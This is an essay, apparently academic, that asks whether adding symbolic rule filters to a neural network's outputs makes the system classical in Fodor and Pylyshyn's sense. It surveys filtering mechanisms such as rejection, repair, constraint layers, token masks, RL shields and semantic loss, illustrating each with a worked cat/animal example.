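# Whether a Symbolic Filter on a Neural Network's Outputs Makes Its Cognition Classical

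## What Fodor and Pylyshyn asked of neural networks

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules and logical reasoning. In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network takes in an image, a sentence or the state of a machine and proposes an answer. A second component, the symbolic filter, checks the answer against a list of rules, called its specification, and rejects, repairs or reweights whatever breaks them. The network and the filter together form a composite system.

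A symbolic filter offers a real but limited guarantee. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe it as relative to a formal specification, meaning that the outputs will satisfy the written rules whatever the network proposed. Some advocates, such as Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, use grander terms. They describe the field as "embedding sound symbolic reasoning into machine learning components" and hope for systems that are reliable and, ultimately, trustworthy.

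Chiatti and colleagues rate reasoning and assurances on separate scales, and they put layers that give rule-breaking outputs zero probability on the assurances scale. They do not make the stronger claim that a network whose outputs must obey logical rules reasons symbolically and therefore deserves trust. That claim conflates reasoning with assurances, and either of its inferences can fail, because a system might obey rules without reasoning with them, or reason with rules and still not deserve trust.

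The classic account of what symbolic reasoning would require is *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the human mind cannot be a neural network at the level of thought. They were writing about models of the mind, so any verdict on output filters has to apply their tests to a case they did not discuss.

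### Networks, labels and rules

A neural network, or connectionist system, consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the scaled signals it receives and changes its own state, called its activation, according to the sum, usually by applying a threshold. The activations and weights together determine what the network does, and the weights are its only memory. Learning consists of adjusting the weights in response to feedback.

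An output label is a name that engineers attach to one of the network's final numbers. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) uses 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. Boxes mark the things on the road, and a network scores each box from 0 to 1 on each of 41 labels, including "pedestrian", "crossing" and "red traffic light". The user picks a threshold that turns each score into a yes or a no.

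A logical rule specifies which combinations of yes and no are allowed. Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote 243 of them for the driving videos. Most (214) forbid two labels from appearing together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time. Longer rules link actions to agents, such as the rule that if something is crossing, it is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Each label enters a rule as an atom, a unit that is either true or false and has no parts the rule can refer to. The 41 labels have about 2.2 trillion possible combinations, of which the rules allow just under five million.

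Rules can also lead to an action. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) gives a rule for a car at a junction: if the light is green and the road is clear, then forward. The English gloss is that the car "can" go, but under the formula it must.

A filter is attractive because it reduces the number of broken rules to zero, and it can do this without changing the network's internals. Without a filter, six networks that were state of the art in 2022, and that had seen the driving data but not the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90 per cent of their predictions. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, states that networks trained only on data learn "statistical regularities, not logical necessities".

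### Two conditions for a classical architecture

Fodor and Pylyshyn agree with the connectionists that minds have representations, internal states that stand for things in the world. The two sides disagree about how those states are built and what causes the mind to move from one to the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn call an architecture classical when it meets two conditions.

1. Its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some are atomic. Others consist of smaller representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on how they fit together.
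2. Its processes are structure-sensitive. An operation applies to a representation because of the representation's form.

The thought that John loves the girl illustrates combinatorial structure. On the classical view, it has one constituent that refers to John, one that refers to the girl and one that expresses loving. Swapping the constituents for John and the girl produces the thought that the girl loves John.

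The standard example of a structure-sensitive operation comes from logic. The operation takes any expression of the form "P and Q" and yields P, however complicated P is. Given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", it yields "(A or B or C)".

Both conditions are meant literally. The parts must exist as physical structures in the brain or machine, and those structures must cause the behaviour. A system that contains symbolic expressions still "does not qualify as a Classical machine" if its operation does not depend on their structure. To decide whether a hybrid system is Classical, one therefore has to find out what its symbols do, as well as whether it has any.

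Some connectionists of the 1980s proposed using sets of features in place of constituents, so that the thought that John loves Mary would be the set {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that if the same mind also believes that Bill hates Sally, the set grows to six features and no longer shows who loves whom. The same six features would fit John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", can fix this, but then the number of basic features climbs towards the number of sentences in a language. The output of a driving network in ROAD-R is also a flat set of labels, but it avoids this ambiguity because each box frames one agent and the labels apply only to that agent.

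### A tape and some nodes

Fodor and Pylyshyn show what is at stake by describing two toy machines that both infer A from "A and B".

The connectionist machine is a small network of labelled nodes, including one labelled "A&B" and another labelled "A". When the "A&B" node becomes active, activity spreads along a connection and activates the "A" node, and the inference from A&B to A consists only of this process.

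The classical machine has a tape on which it writes expressions such as "A", "A&B" and "C&D". It is built so that whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears on the tape, it writes the corresponding P. Given "A&B", it writes "A".

The two machines behave alike on this inference, but the expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains the expression "A", while the "A&B" node contains nothing that means A. The node is only wired to another node, and it could as easily have been wired to a different one. Because "C&D" has the same form as "A&B", the tape machine will also pass from "C&D" to "C" without any further work by its builder. The node machine needs another pair of nodes and another connection.

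The labels make this easy to miss, because "A&B" is a structured expression but the node it labels has no meaningful parts. The labels are only there to help the reader, and the network would go through exactly the same states if all of them were changed, whereas a classical machine behaves differently when the symbols on its tape change. Even replacing an expression with a synonym can alter the course of its computation.

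Fodor and Pylyshyn concede in a footnote that labels can affect how a machine comes about, because designers wire networks to respect what the labels mean. For example, Dana Ballard built a theorem-proving network using a procedure that took a set of labels as input and produced a wired-up machine. The labels affected how the network was built but played no part in its reasoning. Rules that shape a network during training would have the same kind of historical influence.

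The point that labels have no causal role applies to a filtered system only up to the network's last layer. A driving network would compute the same scores if the engineers renamed its "red traffic light" output "banana". But the filter's rules pick out outputs by name, so if someone swapped the names "red traffic light" and "pedestrian", the filter would start to forbid the wrong combinations.

### The four things that need explaining

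Fodor and Pylyshyn base their case on four features of thought that we should expect from a classical architecture but that, they argue, a connectionist architecture leaves to chance.

Productivity is the capacity to think and understand indefinitely many things by finite means. People understand "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" the first time they hear it, and the sentence could be made longer. A machine that builds expressions out of parts can have this capacity, and if it runs out of memory, its owner can add more without changing how it works. Adding units to a neural network, by contrast, changes its wiring and so makes it a different machine.

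Some connectionists did not accept the premise. David Rumelhart and James McClelland noted that almost no one can understand sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and took this as a sign that unbounded recursion is not essential to human thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people struggle with such sentences because their memory is limited. They then set productivity aside as moot and turned to an argument that does not depend on an unbounded capacity.

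That argument concerns systematicity, the tie between abilities by which a mind that can think aRb (a stands in the relation R to b) can also think bRa. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast native speakers with someone who learns English from an enormous phrase book. Because any page of the book can be learnt without the others, such a learner could master "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that it is raining, or that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John.

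People can learn vocabulary piecemeal, as from a phrase book, so someone can know the word "cat" without ever having met "deciduous conifer". Systematicity is a property of syntax, and constituents explain it. If "John loves the girl" has the form noun phrase, transitive verb, noun phrase, then anyone who has mastered that form can also understand "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were a single undivided symbol, understanding one would not bring understanding of another, just as knowing "rabbit" does not bring knowledge of "tree".

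Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point from sentences to thoughts, and from people to animals. An animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but never the one with the triangle larger than the square, would be strange. They grant that whether such animals exist is an empirical question, but say they are prepared to bet that none do. They call a mind made up of unrelated abilities a punctate mind, and hold that there are none.

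Compositionality is the further fact that systematically related thoughts are also related in meaning. It requires a word, or a mental symbol, to make about the same contribution wherever it occurs. "Brown cow" implies "brown" and "cow" because both words keep their meanings in the phrase. The idiom "kicked the bucket" is an exception. Reasoning also depends on compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing in both premises.

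The last of the four is systematicity of inference, which means that a mind that can draw one inference of a logical form can draw others of the same form. Someone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer P from "P and Q". A network can have both abilities or only one, because the nodes for the two premises have no structure in common. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the architecture allows a mind that simplifies premises with one, three or five conjuncts but not two, four or six, or a mind that simplifies only premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

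Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that connectionism treats the contents of a mind as a list. Because a list can contain any collection of items, connectionism would allow a mind to have any collection of abilities.

### What would count as an answer

A connectionist might respond by always including a node for bRa in any network that has one for aRb. Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw this response and found it insufficient because it stipulates that minds are systematic without explaining why. An explanation has to name a mechanism that makes the ability to represent one come with the ability to represent the other.

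Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the point with a language of exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The most efficient way to store it is probably a table with four entries, and a mind that uses the table will be perfectly systematic. But suppose every mind of this kind has all four sentences, never just three. Analyzing the sentences into a, b and R explains this, whereas the table does not, since a table with three entries would work just as well.

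Good behaviour on any number of test cases does not meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of systematicity. Bad behaviour does count against a network, because a network that is not systematic has no systematicity to explain.

Both kinds of consideration appear in the recent debate over a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the challenge. The network learns from a few examples to translate strings of invented words into rows of coloured discs. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested it on 100 new strings from its own test grammar, under every pairing of words with colours. It got 51 strings right under every pairing, 24 under only some and 25 under none. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues found that 179 of its 200 validation puzzles reused combinations of operations from training, so memory may explain part of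 its success. Both groups conclude that the challenge remains unmet. The network's failures are those of one small network with one narrow task, and they don't show what the language models of 2026 can do. The other complaint, that Lake and Baroni offered behaviour where the challenge asks for an explanation, does not depend on the failures.

The classical account has a weakness too. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that one can contrive a symbolic system with gaps, for instance by adding a clause that allows only the symbol *a* in first place. They reply that the gap requires an extra clause, whereas full systematicity does not. Kenneth Aizawa went further, according to *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that compositional representations do not entail systematicity either, so classicism has the same problem as its rival.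 If he is right, the classical account can claim only to make systematicity simpler to achieve, not inevitable. A network with no account of its systematic abilities is still in a worse position.

Another reply is that connectionists never gave up structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts to build structured representations into networks, and Paul Smolensky had a well-developed proposal for doing so. If those attempts succeed, the relevant distinction is between networks with constituents and networks without, and one has to look inside a given network to tell which kind it is.

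### How a network can run a classical mind

Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that brains consist of neurons. They distinguish an architecture from its implementation, the lower-level machinery that realises it. Their example is the VAX, a common computer of the time. Its hardware is a network in which electrical excitation spreads and elements switch state at thresholds, but at the level at which it handles representations it is an orthodox symbol machine. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves noted that simple threshold units are enough to build any computing machine. So a network can implement a classical mind, just as molecules make up rocks and rivers even though geology and chemistry are different sciences.

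Accepting this concession would undermine the connectionists' case, because a network that merely implements a classical system leaves the classical theory of thinking in place. Eliasmith and Bechtel (2003) explain in *Symbolic versus Subsymbolic Computation and Representation* that connectionists who settle for implementation admit that the units below the level of symbols add nothing new to the understanding of cognition. For this reason, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) words the challenge as a demand to explain systematicity "without merely implementing a so-called classical architecture". Implementation is one of four routes that Fodor and Pylyshyn leave open to their opponents.

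Anyone judging a filtered network can take two warnings from this. A system that contains a neural network may still be classical, since the network may be the machinery on which a classical system runs. Explicit rules also don't show that a system is classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn are emphatic about this second point, which people discussing rule-based AI overlook more often than any other part of their paper. A classical machine can have its entire program hard-wired, with no rule written anywhere, but the symbols it works on must be explicit. For example, a program that parses English needs an explicit description of each sentence's structure, but its grammar can stay implicit in the wiring. The 243 rules for driving videos are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a classical architecture.

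The inference is stronger in the other direction. If a cognitive process consults explicit rules, that counts against a connectionist account of it, because a connectionist architecture, as Fodor and Pylyshyn define it, cannot encode and apply rules. A filter does consult explicit rules. Whether this counts against a connectionist account of the composite system depends on whether the filter's work is part of the system's cognition, and we can't determine that from the filter's position after the network.

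Judging a particular system means answering six questions. Their order matters because a rule applied during training can affect a network in ways that a rule applied to its finished outputs cannot.

1. Where do the rules act?
2. Does the filter explain why the system's abilities come in families, so that whatever can represent aRb can also represent bRa, or does it only remove bad outputs?
3. Is the filter part of the system that does the thinking, or a check on that system from outside?
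4. Does the network already have constituents and structure-sensitive processes inside it, whatever the filter does?
5. Has the filter changed the network?
6. Which claims of trustworthiness follow from the answers, and which follow from the filter's guarantee alone, whatever the answers turn out to be?

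## Finding where the rules act in a hybrid system

Engineers can put the same rule in many places. Belle and Marcus refer to "numerous implementation choices" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. These choices differ in what the rules read, what they change and whether anything flows back into the network.

The rules can affect the network in two ways. During training, an error signal can pass through the rules and change the weights. While the system is running, outputs that the rules let through can become part of the network's next input, which changes its activations but not its weights.

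One small example will do for most of the mechanisms. A network takes in a photograph and gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "animal" a probability of 0.4. The rule is that every cat is an animal. If the two outputs are independent, as they are in the simplest classifiers, the probability of each combination is a product:

| Combination | Probability |
|--|--|
| cat and animal | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
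| cat, not animal | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| animal, not cat | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

The rule forbids the second combination, which is also the most probable one. The other three add up to 0.52.

### Reject and retry

The outermost kind of filter checks a finished answer. If the answer breaks a rule, the filter discards it and the system runs the network again.

If the network draws its answers at random according to the table, the filter discards the 48 per cent of draws that include "cat" but not "animal". It takes 1/0.52, or about 1.9, draws on average to get an answer that passes. Of the answers that pass, 61.5 per cent include "cat" (0.32/0.52) and 76.9 per cent include "animal" (0.40/0.52). The filter removes one possibility without changing the relative odds of the other three.

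If a network always returns its most probable answer and that answer is forbidden, retrying will produce the same answer unless the input changes. Retrying can also take too many attempts. If only one answer in 10,000 obeys the rules, the system needs 10,000 draws on average, and valid answers can easily be that rare for long texts with strict requirements. According to Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, current ways of rejecting a language model's unwanted outputs either take too much computation or severely distort the distribution of outputs. Their method accepts a little distortion to save a lot of computation.

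Plain reject-and-retry sends nothing back to the network. A system built on a language model can add the reason for the rejection to the next prompt, so the next attempt starts from a different input.

### Repair

A repairing filter keeps the answer but changes it until it obeys the rules. The simplest repair is clamping. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, describe two ways to clamp scores when one class is a subclass of another. If cat scores 0.8 and animal scores 0.4, the filter can raise animal to 0.8 or lower cat to 0.4.

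Both repairs satisfy the rule, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the first reports a cat and an animal and the second reports neither. The rule only excludes the network's original answer. The engineer who chose the repair decided whether to change the answer about the cat or the answer about the animal.

Longer lists of rules make this choice harder to see. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) describes how a repair tool called CCN+ handles them. The engineer first orders the labels. The tool then rewrites each rule to adjust whichever of its labels comes last, and works through the labels one at a time. If "cat" comes before "animal", our rule becomes "if cat, then animal", and the tool raises the score for "animal". If the order is reversed, the rule becomes "if not animal, then not cat", and the tool lowers the score for "cat".

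Another way to repair an answer is to pick the most probable combination that the rules allow. In the example that is "cat and animal", at 0.32. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, call this semantic conditioning at inference and prove that it never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The proof assumes that the rules are true of every example. If the network's top combination is right, it therefore obeys the rules, and deleting the forbidden combinations leaves it on top.

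This kind of repair changes the network's output numbers after training, so it does not alter the network itself. Ledaguenel and colleagues count this as an advantage because engineers can change the rules without retraining the network.

### Constraint layers

Engineers can also build the filter's arithmetic into the network as its last layer and train the network through it. Training compares the system's output with the right answer and sums up the error in one number, the loss. It then works backwards to find how each weight should change to reduce the loss. This backward pass can go through any step whose output varies smoothly enough with its input, including clamping and renormalising.

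Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use the cat and animal rule as their own illustration. Their layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

where x is the input and y is a combination of labels. The network supplies q, the probability of the combination before the rules apply. The factor c is 1 if the combination obeys the rules and 0 if it does not. Z is the total that remains, 0.52 in the example, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Cat comes out at 0.615 and animal at 0.769, the same figures that rejection gives after many draws, but in a single pass.

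The probability of cat falls and that of animal rises, because 0.48 of the network's 0.8 for cat was on the impossible combination. Clamping animal upwards did not change the probability of cat. The layer's q need not treat labels as independent, so it can also capture a tendency for two labels to occur together.

The formulas in Ledaguenel and colleagues give the size of the change in training. Suppose the photograph does show a cat. Without the layer, the training signal on each raw score (the number the network produces before converting it to a probability) is the gap between the probability and the truth, which is 0.2 for cat and 0.6 for animal. With the layer, the signal is the gap after renormalising, which is 0.385 for cat and 0.231 for animal. The signal now falls mostly on the cat score, because the layer already raises the probability of animal from 0.4 to 0.769.

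Training through a clamp can push a network's scores in the wrong direction. An example adapted from Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz is a photograph of a dog that the network scores 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for animal. The layer raises the animal output to 0.3, copying the cat score. Because a dog is an animal, an ordinary loss calls for a higher animal output, which only a higher cat score can produce. Training therefore raises the cat score and leaves the network's own animal score unchanged. The problem grows with the number of broader classes above "cat". With ten, the ordinary loss doesn't push the cat score down until it exceeds about 0.91.

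They fix this with a modified loss that uses the cat score as the "animal" score only when the photograph shows a cat. When it shows a dog, the loss pushes the cat score down and the animal score up. On a test with nine overlapping classes, the same layer scored 0.938 with the ordinary loss and 0.974 with the modified one, on a measure of precision and recall with a maximum of 1.

Another of their experiments compared repair added after training with a layer present during training. The classes were regions of a plane. The narrower class was a small rectangle, and the broader class was that rectangle together with a larger one. A tiny network with repair added afterwards did poorly when the rectangles lay apart and well when the small one lay mostly inside the large one. The network trained through the layer did well in every position. With the rectangles apart, only its narrower output detected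 points in the small rectangle, and the layer copied that result to the broader output. The raw score for the broader class therefore did not cover the whole class, and its label would mislead a reader who took it at face value.

*GHiML* (2026), which classifies images of the seabed, calls this design the predominant framework for labels arranged in a hierarchy. Newer layers handle other kinds of rule. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) mixes logical rules with numerical limits and moves each output onto the set of permitted values during both training and use. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints, such as physical laws, by moving the output towards the permitted set in small steps, which under certain mathematical conditions bring it as close as the engineer wants. *Casper* (2026) aims for a layer that fits any network and needs only the rules from the engineer.

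A constraint layer modifies the output of the layer below it. During training it also shapes the weights, but once training ends, it no longer affects the layers below it.

### Token masks

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the system picks a token. The model then reads the text so far, including the new token, before the next step. A token mask acts after the model assigns the probabilities and before the system picks a token.

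The rules here are usually a grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language or a data format. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the partial text and returns the tokens that could legally come next. The system sets every other token's probability to zero and renormalises the rest. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies may not provide if they offer the model only through an online service. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) lists several engines that now do this filtering quickly, some by computing in advance which tokens fit which parts of the grammar.

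Suppose a model has to fill in a field with "true" or "false", and its probabilities are 0.5 for "true", 0.3 for "maybe" and 0.2 for "false". The mask removes "maybe" and rescales the other two, so "true" rises to 0.5/0.7, or about 0.714, and "false" to about 0.286. The chosen token then becomes input to every later step. Three times in ten, the model would have written "maybe" but now has to continue from "true" or "false", perhaps by giving a reason for that answer. The mask filters only the outputs, but through them it also changes the model's later activations, while the weights stay the same.

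The order in which the model writes its answers also affects the result. Suppose it fills in two fields, one for whether the photograph shows a cat and one for whether it shows an animal, with the same independent probabilities as before (0.8 for cat and 0.4 for animal). The mask doesn't restrict the first field, because either value can still lead to a legal answer. If the cat field comes first, the model writes "cat: yes" with probability 0.8, and the mask then allows only "animal: yes". Overall, cat comes out at 0.8 and animal at 0.88. If the animal field comes first, animal comes out at 0.4 and cat at 0.32, since the mask forces "cat: no" whenever the model writes "animal: no". Removing the forbidden answers while keeping the odds among the rest would give 0.615 for cat and 0.769 for animal in either order.

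A mask can make some permitted strings far more likely than they should be. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a grammar that permits 17 strings of five digits: five zeros, or a one followed by any four zeros and ones. A model that gives every string of zeros and ones the same probability should produce five zeros one time in 17. With a mask, it does so half the time, because zero and one are equally likely first digits, and after a zero the mask permits only zeros.

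To get the right odds, the system would have to weight each candidate token by the probability that the text will end up legal after it. The weight is 0.4 for "cat: yes" and 1 for "cat: no", which gives 0.32 against 0.20, or a probability of 0.615 for "cat: yes". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masking and this exact method can differ. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact method generally impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of every legal continuation. *AdapTrack* (2025) treats these odds as the standard to aim for, meaning that any two legal texts should keep the ratio of probabilities that the model gave them.

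A mask can also make a model produce text it would rarely have produced otherwise. In a toy example from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the legal tokens never had more than 0.53 of the model's probability at any step, and had almost none at the first few. The model then had to continue from tokens to which it had given very low probability. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) accordingly limits its guarantees to "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers".

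Masking does not change the weights unless engineers train the model with the mask applied, as in GrammarRL. There, the model generates text under the mask, receives a reward for the whole text and updates its weights based on that reward, so the mask affects the weights as well as the activations.

### Shields before or after an agent's choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. A shield keeps the agent from breaking a safety rule during and after learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put the shield.

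An agent might tag photographs one tag at a time, under the rule that it can add "cat" only to a photograph already tagged "animal". A shield placed before the choice gives the agent a list of permitted actions. For an untagged photograph, the list includes adding "animal" and stopping, but not adding "cat". A shield placed after the choice lets the agent pick any action. If the agent picks "cat" too early, the shield substitutes a permitted action, such as adding "animal". The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first permitted one.

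A good shield blocks actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. The main example in Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once its valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds, and up to two litres a second may flow in while it is open. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but it could make an overflow unavoidable, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. To find such limits, the designers treat the problem as a game between the controller and the environment, and compute the states from which the controller can always stay safe.

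The shield's input is the state of the environment, or a simplified label for it, plus the chosen action in the second arrangement. It doesn't use the network's internals, so the same shield works with almost any learning method.

The feedback the agent gets in training depends on where the shield sits. If the shield comes before the agent, the agent can choose only from safe actions. If it comes after, the designers must decide what reward to give the agent when the shield replaces an unsafe action. They can penalize the agent, which teaches it to avoid the action but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will. Or they can give it the reward that the substitute earned, but then the agent may learn that the unsafe action is a good choice, since the shield always replaces it with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case.

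Designers can instead add a shield after the agent has finished learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, but the agent may perform worse. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared shielding during and after training on tasks such as cruise control and an oil pump. Agents trained under a shield learned strategies that worked well within its limits, while agents shielded only afterwards had sometimes learned an unsafe strategy that the shield kept overruling. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that a shield that intervenes only at the last moment can make the system swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region. But leaving the shield off does not produce a safe agent. In a test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent crossing a slippery floor beside lava earned reasonable rewards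 but fell into the lava throughout training.

Shields have since moved to language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, translate a company's written procedures into logical formulas, for example that nobody may book travel before checking the distance. When the agent proposes a call, the system checks it against the formulas. It can deliver the verdict in two ways:

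- A prompt shield blocks the forbidden call and returns a text message that quotes the broken rule and suggests a permitted next call. The message becomes part of the agent's input.
- A token shield gives the tokens of forbidden calls a probability of zero and also raises the probability of calls that would move the task forward, by more each time the agent puts them off.

MENTOR checks the finished call again because the token shield constrains each argument separately, and two arguments that are harmless alone can be forbidden together.

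Anand and colleagues counted a task as done only if an agent completed it correctly in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, the small open model Llama 3.1 completed none without a shield, 43 per cent with the token shield and 76 per cent with the prompt shield. Stronger models generally gained most from the prompt shield, since they could act on its advice. Shields that only blocked calls did worse, often because agents kept repeating the blocked call. The suggestions matter as much as the prohibitions, and a shield that makes suggestions does more than check the agent's output.

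### Rules as a training penalty

Rules can also act only during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) measures how far a network is from obeying a rule by the probability that a random draw from its outputs would obey it. The semantic loss is proportional to minus the logarithm of that probability. For the photograph it is −ln 0.52, or 0.65. If the network were certain to obey the rule, it would be −ln 1, or zero. Training adds this number, times a weight the engineers choose, to the ordinary loss.

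Differentiating the formula shows that the loss rises at a rate of 0.6/0.52, or about 1.15, as the cat probability increases, and falls at a rate of 0.8/0.52, or about 1.54, as the animal probability increases. The penalty therefore pushes the cat probability down and the animal probability up, with the stronger push on animal. It contains no information about the photograph, so only the ordinary loss prevents the network from bringing it to zero by never reporting a cat.

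Because the penalty doesn't depend on labels, training can also use unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 100 labelled images and a large number of unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. The network reached 98.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.5 per cent for the same kind of network trained only on the labelled images.

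A semantic loss applies the rule only during training. The finished network still reflects the rule's influence, but it can again give cat 0.8 and animal 0.4. A semantic loss is therefore not a symbolic filter, though people often discuss the two together. Ahmed and colleagues compared them on a task that asks for the path with the lowest total weight across a map from a computer game, where the output has to form a connected path. An ordinary network produced a valid path 56.9 per cent of the time, one trained with the semantic loss 61.2 per cent, and one with their constraint layer 100 per cent. The layer also found the best path more often, 78.2 per cent of the time against 59.4 for the semantic loss and 55.0 for the ordinary network. Valid answers can still be wrong. On a task of ranking sushi by a person's taste, every ranking from the constraint layer was valid, but only 20.8 per cent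 were correct.

### A solver that derives the answer

In all the mechanisms so far, the network produces an answer, or at least probabilities over answers, and the rules narrow or adjust it. In some hybrids, the rules instead derive answers that the network doesn't produce. For example, the network might assign a probability of 0.8 to the photograph showing a cat. A separate reasoning program then applies the rule that every cat is an animal and derives that the photograph shows an animal with probability at least 0.8, so the network needs no output for "animal".

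Removing the rules is a simple way to tell the two designs apart. The filtered network still gives an answer about animals, though possibly an impossible one, but the second system gives none.

The linguist Shalom Lappin, in *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025), classifies hybrids in a similar way. In an injective hybrid, engineers build symbolic structure into the network through its architecture or training data. In a federative hybrid, the network and a symbolic reasoner each run in their own way and exchange results through an interface.

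Lappin finds little benefit from injection. Adding grammatical trees to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the late 2010s, raised accuracy by one or two percentage points on most tasks. Federative systems did better in the cases he reviews. In one, a network extracted labels from images and a logic program learned rules from the labels. This system needed much less training data than purely neural systems and stayed accurate on rotated images. In another, the 2024 language model GPT-4o translated problems such as finding the shortest round trip into a program for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. The combination did much better than GPT-4o alone, but Llama 3.1, from the same year, did not do well with the same solver. Lappin calls the advantage of federative systems "still a conjecture".

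Output filters fit awkwardly into this scheme. A filter added after training leaves the network and the rules independent, as in a federative hybrid. But the federative systems that Lappin praises get their results from a reasoner that works out the answer, so their success is not evidence for a filter that only checks answers. Constraint layers and semantic losses are closer to injection, because the rules affect the weights. However, none of Lappin's injective examples is a constraint layer, and Ahmed and colleagues report a gain of 23 percentage points in exact paths, far larger than any in his survey. Path-finding is a favourable case, since the rules exclude almost every possible output.

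An older classification by Henry Kautz sorts hybrid systems by which component calls on which. Bougzime, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) write his types as formulas in *Unlocking the Potential of Generative AI through Neuro-Symbolic Architectures*. In the type written Neuro | Symbolic, the two components take turns. For instance, a driving system's network might report a stop sign in the middle of a motorway, and the reasoner sends the image back for another look. Reject-and-retry with feedback belongs to this type. Another type builds the rules into the loss, as Xu and colleagues do. In Neuro[Symbolic], the network calls a reasoning engine while it works and uses the result. The formula is y = f(x, g(z)), where f is the network, g is the engine and z is what the network passes to it. A warehouse robot works this way if it hands a blocked route to a path-finding program and then carries on.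 A filter that only inspects finished answers fits none of these three types well.

For each mechanism, the table gives the point at which the rules act, the result for the photograph and what returns to the network.

| Mechanism | Where the rules act | Cat 0.8, animal 0.4 becomes | What flows back into the network |
|--|--|--|--|
| Reject and retry | On the finished answer | 0.615 and 0.769 among accepted answers | Nothing, unless the next prompt includes the reason for rejection |
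| Repair after training | On the output numbers | 0.8 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the repair | Nothing |
| Constraint layer | In the last layer, during training and use | 0.615 and 0.769 by renormalising; 0.8 and 0.8 by clamping | Training signals, which change the weights |
| Token mask | Between the probabilities and the choice of each token | 0.8 and 0.88, or 0.32 and 0.4, depending on which field comes first | Each chosen token, as input to the next step; the weights change only if training uses the mask |
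| Shield before the choice | On the list of available actions | No "cat" tag on offer until "animal" is there | The results of permitted actions; the weights change if the shield is on during training |
| Shield after the choice | On the chosen action | A premature "cat" tag replaced by a permitted action | The results of the substitute, sometimes a punishment or a message |
| Semantic loss | In the loss, during training only | 0.8 and 0.4, with a penalty of 0.65 in training | Training signals, which change the weights |
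| Solver or planner | After the network, producing the answer | Animal derived at 0.8 or more | Nothing, unless the two components take turns |

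## Testing whether the filter explains systematic abilities

Engineers add filters so that outputs obey rules, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a mechanism that gives every mind able to think aRb the ability to think bRa as well. They did not discuss filters, but their test can be applied to one. We can take a network that has only one ability of such a pair, add the filter, and check whether the missing ability appears and, if so, where it came from.

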